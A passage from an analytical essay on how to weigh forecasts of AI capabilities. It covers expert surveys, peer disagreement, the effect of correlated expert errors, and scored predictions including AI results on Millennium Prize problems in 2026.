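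Their objection applies equally to optimists' failed forecasts. Simon's mistake in 1965 is a reason to distrust forecasts based, as his was, on a few impressive programs, but it gives little reason to distrust a forecast based on a long measured trend.

A bad record among sceptics can also raise a forecast only so far, as Ord and colleagues' formula shows. In the earlier example, 80% trust in an argument for a limit, with a 30% chance of success if the argument was unsound, gave a 6.8% chance of success overall. If a bad record for arguments of that kind halved the trust to 40%, the overall chance would rise to 18.4%. With no trust in the argument at all, it would still be only 30%, because discrediting the argument doesn't show anyone how to do the task.

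## What experts believe about the limits, and how to weigh their disagreement

Past forecasts give such different starting points that many people would rather ask experts. Researchers have surveyed thousands of them, but the results depend heavily on the wording of the questions, and hundreds of experts who rely on the same evidence can be wrong in the same way.

### Whether scaling will be enough

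The most quoted figure comes from a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely" when asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. AAAI (2025) published the survey in March with a report by 24 senior researchers. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% worked mainly in universities, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Digital Journal took the survey result as support for LeCun, who had just said that scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

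The answers support him on scaling, but they include no date or probabilities. One person may use "unlikely" for a 5% chance and another for a 35% chance. It is also unclear whether "current approaches" include a model that writes and runs programs. Many respondents seem to have had a combination like that in mind. Of those who answered the questions about reasoning, 62% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, meaning explicit rules and logic. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, the vast majority doubted that neural networks alone would be enough. These people expect one technique to reach a limit, but they also have an idea of how to get past it.

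Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body. The 76% is therefore probably a share of fewer than 475 people, and those with strong views on AGI may have been more likely to answer.

In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, judged that the AI systems of September 2025 lacked the general abilities needed to automate mental work on a large scale. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. The barriers they found were that AI did badly on certain kinds of task, was too unreliable, adapted poorly to new situations and rarely had original insights. Much of the earlier progress on these weaknesses had come from more computing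 power. They expected that to continue, but were unsure how much of the remaining progress would need new research ideas.

This is more useful than a vote because it lists eight indicators of progress and suggests evidence relevant to each, so readers can check whether a barrier remains. The indicator about original insights has become outdated fastest. A year later, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

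### A panel that forecasts every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The survey also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Most questions have precise rules for deciding what happened, and the institute pays more for accurate forecasts. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

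Only 57 of the 1,640 people on the institute's industry list answered the survey, or 3.5%. Among computer scientists, 8.5% answered. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the make-up of their original list, and their main results hardly changed. But reweighting can't correct for differences they didn't record. If the engineers who know most about unreleased models are also the least likely to fill in a survey, their views will be missing.

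In August and September 2025 the panel considered seven possible weaknesses of AI. For each, panellists forecast what share of LEAP's experts would still call it a serious limitation at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts:

| Weakness | Median forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
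| Working with other AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Generalising to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Acting in the physical world | 50% | 30–75% |
| Knowing what it doesn't know, and learning as it goes | 55% | 30–70% |

The median expert didn't expect a large majority to call any of these weaknesses serious in 2030. For acting in the physical world, a tenth of the experts forecast less than 20% and another tenth forecast more than 90%. The experts at least distinguished between the weaknesses, whether or not they ranked them correctly, while the public's median forecasts were all between 25% and 35%.

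The experts were forecasting a vote, so their answers are hard to read as beliefs about AI. An expert who answers 50% for generalisation may expect the panel to split evenly, or may see an even chance that somebody solves the problem and expect everyone to agree either way. Opinions about what counts as "serious" may also change. A system that remembers a month of work would have impressed people in 2025, but by 2030 they may complain about one that forgets after a year.

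The written reasons are more informative. Experts who gave low figures thought that more computing power and data, or better training after pretraining, would fix most of the listed weaknesses. Those who gave high figures often said that the weaknesses were connected and that "we need entirely new architectures". One wrote of the last weakness in the table, "I don't know how to solve this with RL", meaning reinforcement learning. Not knowing a solution today is weak evidence about what will be possible in five years. A robotics researcher expected slow progress in the physical world because robots have very little data to learn from, and collecting more means putting robots to work in real places. That is a better reason, because other people can check how much data there is and how fast it is growing.

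In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked again, as it had in its first survey, how important AI will be by 2040. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Although the averages rose, 11% of participants lowered their answer by more than one level, while 15% raised theirs by more than one. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

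The same survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a strong professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. Someone could hold these views and still answer "unlikely" to the AAAI question, because LEAP's question allows any technique, including ones nobody has invented.

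### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's first questions described three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. Panellists forecast what share of the panel would choose each as the best match. The average expert's answer was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid.

Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* that even the slow version contained a great deal of progress. In that version, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. No option described a world in which AI hardly improves, so panellists might have taken the slow version as the least progress that anyone sensible would expect.

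Connacher Murphy of the institute replied that the question asked for the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as slow. He added that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. His reply clarifies how to interpret the answers, but it doesn't show that the choice of scenarios had no effect on them. To test that, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a set of scenarios with a lower starting point. Bouchard also called the slow scenario "nearly AGI or AGI outright", which looks like an exaggeration now that leading models can finish some week-long software tasks.

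Bouchard also objected that the institute had reported the forecast vote shares as probabilities, as if experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two experts can forecast the same vote share even if one thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as the other does. Suppose one expert thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 75% of the panel to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 10% to do so if it doesn't. The forecast share is 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 23%. A second expert thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely but has less faith in the panel, and expects 80% to vote for "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. The forecast share is again 23% (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2). The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its report.

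### Every task, or every occupation

A survey from October 2023 shows how far wording alone can move an answer. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. The researchers put it decades later, as others had in two earlier surveys:

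| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who were asked about occupations first had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs, such as a surgeon's, may have made people notice difficulties that they wouldn't think of when asked about "every task".

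Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. When people named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, their combined forecast put it 17 years away. When others gave probabilities for fixed years, the combined forecast was 34 years. Bouchard mentions a more extreme case from an earlier survey by the institute that runs LEAP. The median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "one in so many" and were shown examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

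The researchers gave these dates before reasoning models existed, so the dates are out of date, but the gap between them still shows that a survey can mislead if it asks its question in only one way. Both figures come from the same survey, yet a reader who saw only 2116 would think AI researchers were very sceptical, while one who saw only 2047 would think they expected human-level machines within a generation.

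### When someone equally well informed disagrees

Better wording would still leave real disagreement. Across LEAP's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Philosophers have asked what people should do when an epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence who is equally good at judging it, disagrees with them.

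*Epistemology of Disagreement* (David Christensen, 2007) gives a standard example. Two friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are good at this and have been right about equally often. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each friend should become much less confident in their own answer, and about equally confident in the other's.

Adam Elga proposed a general rule in *Reflection and Disagreement*, published the same year. Before you work through a question, you can estimate how likely you are to be right if you and your friend disagree. Elga's rule is that you should keep that estimate if you do disagree. An estimate of 50% should stay at 50%, however convincing your own reasoning feels, because your friend's reasoning feels just as convincing to your friend.

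The rule's implications for forecasts are less obvious. Suppose one expert gives a system built on a language model a 5% chance of doing some job by 2030, and a peer gives it 60%. The simple average is 32.5%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, another common method, gives about 22%. So even if the two experts agree to give their forecasts equal weight, they still have to choose how to average them.

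Thomas Kelly objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence. If the evidence supports 10%, and one peer correctly says 10% while the other misreads it and says 90%, splitting the difference moves both to 50%, which the evidence doesn't support. He argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that a reasonable belief depends on the original evidence as well as on the disagreement, so the peer who read the evidence correctly should move less.

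Both people will think they read the evidence correctly, so Kelly's view is most useful when one of them can show the other the mistake, as Lawsen did with Apple's unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. An expert who says that language models need an entirely new architecture usually has nothing comparable to show. When neither side can demonstrate the other's error, Elga and Christensen give better advice, and confidence near 0% or 100% is hard to justify if an informed peer disagrees.

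### Who counts as a peer

We still need a way to identify peers. With restaurant bills, the friends can check who was right last time. Elga pointed out that this is much harder in disputes such as the one over abortion, because the two sides also disagree about many related questions. Each has already concluded that the other is often wrong, so neither regards the other as a peer. The same problem arises with AI, where people who think language models understand nothing also tend to dismiss the benchmarks that impress their opponents. Christensen argues that you must judge someone's reliability without relying on the disputed reasoning. For AI, that means looking at, for example, their past forecasts and access to evidence.

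No group understands in enough detail how trained systems work, or what further training could make of them, to settle the matter. Theorists know which limits have been proved and under which assumptions. People who build the models have seen unpublished experiments, including failed ones. Good outside forecasters know how often similar predictions come true and are practised at stating probabilities. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill.

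Who deserves more weight therefore depends on the claim. A builder may already have seen an unreleased model do what others say no model will do by next summer. If the claim is that no extension will ever work, recent experiments help much less, and a theorist with a relevant proof should get more weight. For predictions about fifteen years from now, it isn't clear that either knows more than a careful outsider.

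Each group also has interests. As Digital Journal notes, predictions that AGI is close help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies are spending on hardware. A professor who has spent a career on logic-based AI has reason to welcome the claim that neural networks need logic, and AAAI's chapter on reasoning proposes an effort to publicise the importance and success of formal methods. Forecasters have interests too. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, disputes the institute's summary of a LEAP question about when AI will beat them. It says the answer is superforecasters working together with AI. An interest is a reason to check an argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. LeCun doubted that scaling would be enough while he worked for Meta, which had a great deal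 to gain from it.

In LEAP's first three surveys, the differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy were small and rarely statistically significant, so profession explains little of their disagreement. Perhaps inside knowledge doesn't help much with these questions, or perhaps the groups have all read the same things. The exception is the company leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than most of the panel.

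### How many opinions is 475?

If the experts have all read the same things, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Averaging many estimates works because individual errors partly cancel out, but errors that everyone shares don't. Murphy and colleagues note that the usual case for the wisdom of crowds assumes independent and unbiased judgements.

There is a simple formula for the effect. Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, each expert's error has variance σ², and any two experts' errors have correlation r. The variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m experts had completely independent errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

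m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 475 experts with r = 0.3, this is 475/143.2, or about 3.3. The table compares AAAI's 24 panel members, its 475 respondents and Grace's 2,778 respondents.

| Experts | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 24 | 11.2 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| 475 | 475 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

However many people take part, m can't exceed 1/r. When the correlation r is 0.3, a survey of thousands gives hardly more information than a committee of 24.

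This greatly changes how much evidence a majority provides. Suppose all 475 AAAI respondents had answered the question about scaling, splitting 361 to 114, and each had a 60% chance of being right. If they were independent, each vote in the majority's lead of 247 would multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5, giving implausible odds of about 3 × 10⁴³ to one. If the respondents were worth only 3.3 independent people, the same split would amount to a lead of 1.7 votes. That would roughly double the odds, moving someone who started at 50% to 67%. This is only a rough way to adjust a vote, since the formula behind the 3.3 was derived for averages of numbers, but treating the respondents as independent is far more misleading.

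Nobody knows the right value of r for claims about the limits of AI, because r measures how strongly experts' errors are correlated, and we can't observe an error until we know the outcome. The spread of answers in a survey doesn't reveal r either. If every expert's forecast is 20 points too low for the same reason, the spread is the same as if the forecasts were centred on the truth. Close agreement doesn't show that r is high, since experts may agree because they have all seen good evidence and are right.

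LEAP contains a small example of a shared error. Before forecasting what share of American work hours would involve generative AI by 2030, every panellist saw a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version implied about 4.1%. If the low figure pulled forecasts down, it did so for everyone who relied on it, and recruiting more panellists would not have helped. Beliefs about AI's limits also have common sources, such as a famous paper, the models the public can use, or the assumption that a system will have to answer without tools.

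Adding different kinds of evidence helps more than adding people. If r is 0.3, another 475 similar respondents would raise the survey's value from 3.32 independent experts to 3.33. One equally good expert whose errors were unrelated to everyone else's would raise it to about 4.3, if we gave that expert enough weight. Such an expert would have to rely on something the others haven't used, such as an unpublished experiment or a new proof.

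## Forecasts of AI capabilities scored against what happened

Errors that experts share become visible only when their forecasts can be checked against what happened. A small number of forecasts about AI can now be checked, and most of the errors came from expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### A tournament that closed before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which people forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, and tried to persuade one another. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part, and that they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts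 with those answers.

Four of the answers concerned AI. Language models had taken three benchmarks, or standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages). AI systems had also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025. These are the probabilities people had given to what happened:

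| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Even an excellent forecaster spreads probability over many possible benchmark scores, so the low figures for the benchmarks are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem. The Olympiad forecasts are easier to score because whether AI had won gold by then was a yes-or-no question. The superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and a logarithmic score of 3.77, and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84 and 2.45. Someone who had no idea and said 50% would have scored better, with 0.25 and 0.69. Under the Brier rule, always forecasting 2.3% for events of this kind is better than always forecasting 8.6% only if they happen less than about 5.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

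All four outcomes depended on how fast language models were improving, so multiplying their probabilities understates the chance that all four would happen. For the superforecasters, the product is about one in 32,000, which would prove that something was badly wrong with their view of AI if the outcomes had been independent. If one unexpected burst of progress was bound to produce all of them or none, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3%, or about one in 43. For the experts, the range runs from one in 500 to one in 12. For both groups, the true chance is somewhere in between, probably nearer the higher figure. By the formula used earlier for experts with correlated errors, four questions with a correlation of 0.7 are worth about 1.3 independent ones.

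The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. So although the participants underestimated AI progress, they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

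Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

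Always predicting no change would also have missed the Olympiad gold. It did well on average because most of the questions were not about AI.

### The Millennium Prize question

In August and September 2025, LEAP, the institute's monthly panel, asked about much harder mathematics, the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute named these seven problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved. LEAP asked for the probability that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving another by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

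The median expert said 10%, 20% and 60%, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them said 50% or more and another quarter said 10% or less. For 2040, a tenth said 95% or more and another tenth said 10% or less.

Many of the low forecasts rested on a claim about what AI could not do. Several people wrote that the task needed "entirely new architectures", and one wrote that a "pattern matching paradigm doesn't extend to the deep creativity required". An expert in the field thought current AI could apply known techniques but could not do "this sort of creative mathematical work at all". A mathematician gave little weight to the Olympiad medals, arguing that Olympiad problems can be solved with known methods in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Another forecaster argued that reinforcement learning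 needs problems with answers that can be scored, and that nobody had managed this for mathematics beyond the level of human experts.

People with high forecasts answered that mathematics is unusually easy to check, and that steady improvement plus tools such as Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, might be enough. Many also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said in January 2025 that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and that he expected a solution within 12 to 18 months. Someone on the other side quoted the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them.

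Forecasters who gave low probabilities also used a base rate of one solution in the 25 years since the prizes began. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). The table compares this chance with the forecasts of the median expert and of Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster who helped write the LEAP report. He explains his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

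| By the end of | One solution per 25 years | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 19% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 46% | 60% | 80% |

For the two nearer dates, the median expert's forecast is almost exactly what the old rate implies, so it includes almost no increase from AI before 2030. The experts may not have calculated their forecasts from that rate, since a median can match it by chance when people disagree this much. The old rate also counts solutions by anyone, so it can be used to estimate AI's chances only if AI helps with every solution.

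Mayland rejected the figure of 25 years, saying that the problems are about a century old on average and that people have solved one. For seven problems, that is one success in roughly 700 years of combined waiting. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the six remaining problems is solved by 2030 is only about 4%. This is the reference-class problem again, since the two rates give answers that differ by a factor of four. Mayland didn't take his 40% from either rate. Hassabis's statement influenced it most, and Mayland spent some time deciding whether to believe that statement.

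### Autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 AI agents found the proof, running on a model that the public can't use. In OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones. They found the proof about 88 hours after starting, and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The solution includes a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

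On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about prime numbers that Armstrong and colleagues had used as their example of an unpredictable goal. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude, guiding a search that started in a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. The people who maintain Lean's library of mathematics verified it the next day.

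If solutions still came at a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of two or more between LEAP's survey and that November would have been about one in a thousand. The rate had changed, although the low forecasters had assumed it would stay the same.

Their other reason, that AI of the current kind can't do creative mathematics, held up no better and is now very hard to maintain. That claim is either right or wrong, so one event can count strongly against it, even though one event can't show that a forecast of 20% was a mistake. A defender might say that OpenAI's unreleased model could have a new architecture, or that people did the creative part. On the second point, the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone and stressed that OpenAI itself describes it as the work of mathematicians and AI models together. But LEAP's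 question also counted substantial help from AI.

OpenAI's agents tried every open Millennium problem and solved one. In early September, someone could have reported that 10,000 agents had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but eleven weeks later Alpöge and Claude had proved it.

Solved problems do not yet count toward the forecast, because LEAP's question requires recognition by the Clay Institute. For AI's role to count as "substantially assist", a panel of five mathematicians in the relevant field must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* require publication in an approved outlet, a wait of at least two years after publication, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Even if an approved outlet had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day it was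 announced, Clay couldn't consider it before September 2028.

So the forecast for 2027 will almost certainly resolve as "no". Mayland had read the rules and gave 2% for that reason. An expert who gave 10% because AI wasn't creative enough will also get an excellent Brier score, 0.01, for a belief that turned out to be false. (Some low forecasters did cite the two-year wait, and they deserve their score.)

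The result for 2030 is still open. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the first proof appeared, and a similar delay now would run past the deadline. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute says that the "unhurried nature of the evaluation process remains valuable". If recognition comes by the end of 2030, the median expert's 20% will score 0.64 and Mayland's 40% will score 0.36. If it comes later, the scores will be 0.04 and 0.16, and the more sceptical forecast will score better even though the mathematics was finished four years before the deadline.

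Forecasters on Metaculus were also cautious. In November 2025 they gave a 38% chance that AI would solve the next Millennium problem (isinlor, 2020). In June 2026, three months before OpenAI's announcement, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) had a median date of December 2035. Only 17 people had answered that question. A solution counts only if the AI works independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof, so neither of the autumn's results clearly qualifies.

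AI has not solved all the Millennium problems. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, the Hodge conjecture and P versus NP as unsolved. OpenAI's AI has constructed the theory that the Yang–Mills problem asks for, which is half of the problem, but nobody has proved the other half, that the theory has a "mass gap".

### Forecasts of test scores

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts how well the best AI system would do on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

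The experts did less badly than this suggests. A reader of the report pointed out that the test set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and together they had solved three. One extra problem moves the score by nearly seven points, and the forecasting question counts the best score by any model on any set, so a lucky run can raise the result. Still, the true answer for 2030 can't now be lower than the median expert's forecast.

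Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, when LEAP asked about METR's time horizon at 80% reliability instead of 50%. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos while people were still answering.

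A group with very different views did better. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, invited its readers to forecast 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, helped analyse the answers. Most of the 421 participants had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

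| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
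| Americans naming technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some participants also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, but only 58% of those for revenue did. Even people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it.

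One new model can move forecasts a lot, as happened with FrontierMath, a set of math problems with answers that a program can check. A quarter of the problems are at the level of a very good undergraduate or an Olympiad, half need graduate training, and a quarter need a specialist. The best score was 2% until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had reached about 25%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement, and about 10% too high after it. The Epoch AI researcher who wrote up the survey also overestimated the score, predicting in May 2025 that it would clearly pass 50% by December.

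LEAP asked its experts about the same benchmark in the summer of 2025, when the best score Epoch AI had measured was 19%. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert forecast a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. By the end of 2025, the best score had risen nearly two-fifths of the way from 19% to the experts' 75%.

These results don't show that people who expect powerful AI soon are better forecasters. AI Digest's readers had to look ahead one year and LEAP's experts five, so the two groups are hard to compare. Within the AI Digest survey, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about the long-run risks.

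### Forecasts that came true late or not at all

Errors in the other direction are easy to find among public figures. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions. Of the five settled by September, only the prediction of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 had come true. The four that failed were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon be writing 90% of code.

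One in five is a poor score, but the site picks "the loudest public predictions", and loud predictions tend to be extreme. Some were also late rather than wrong. Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude had written more than 90% of the code at Anthropic, Amodei's company, in September. That was about a year after his date, and the figure covers only the company that makes Claude. Hassabis was about two months late, counting from his outer limit of a year and a half, and OpenAI, rather than his own company, announced the proof.

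Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did so less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about timing, and things they had promised in six months took between six and 18. Todd isn't a neutral judge, since he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, but he also marks his own forecasts as too slow.

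Sceptics' failed predictions about the AI business should be counted separately from their failed predictions about what AI can do. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* checks the record of a widely quoted critic of the AI industry. Its most detailed example is Zitron's claim in November 2024 that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. All three have grown quickly since, but the claim was about business and would have been just as wrong if language models had never improved. Someone could also be right about what the models can't do and wrong about whether selling them is profitable.

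Luu's modest rule about capability is that people who say something can never happen are probably wrong if it is already happening. Carlini remembers researchers who made this mistake, obvious as it sounds. Luu is also critical of optimists, and in an earlier review of predictions by well-known futurists, including Kurzweil, found them mostly wrong in both their conclusions and their reasoning.

### AI systems as forecasters

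If people are too slow to expect progress in AI, one might ask the machines. An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary leading model inside a program that takes it through a long research process, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, explains. On general questions about politics, business and the like, these systems have become very good:

- In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the best of them were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.
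- In September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time.
- Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is well within chance. A year earlier they had led by 20.

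Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected that the models might be the wrong tool, because they didn't seem able to produce insights near the edge of human knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), he says that the claim was probably true when he made it but no longer is. He gave up his suspicion about insight when the models began solving open problems in mathematics. He now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. Alexander notes that people who simply extended the trend had done better, having long expected AI to overtake the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

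However, AI systems, like people, underestimate how quickly science will advance. In 2026, researchers tested six leading models on advances in eight scientific fields made after the models' training data ended. The models were often good at naming the mechanism behind an advance, but they did little better than chance at judging whether it was feasible. They also consistently predicted that advances would come later than they did. Giving them more of the science known beforehand helped but did not fix the problem.

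In *Will an LLM solve any Millennium Math problem before 2035?*, Opper put that question to six models, and all six answered no. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote that the problems demanded creativity "far beyond pattern-matching", which is nearly word for word what LEAP's low forecasters had said. Models learn from what people write, so this is probably the same opinion repeated, and a forecaster who consults both an expert and a chatbot about the limits of AI may have heard only one independent view.

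### Which questions people asked

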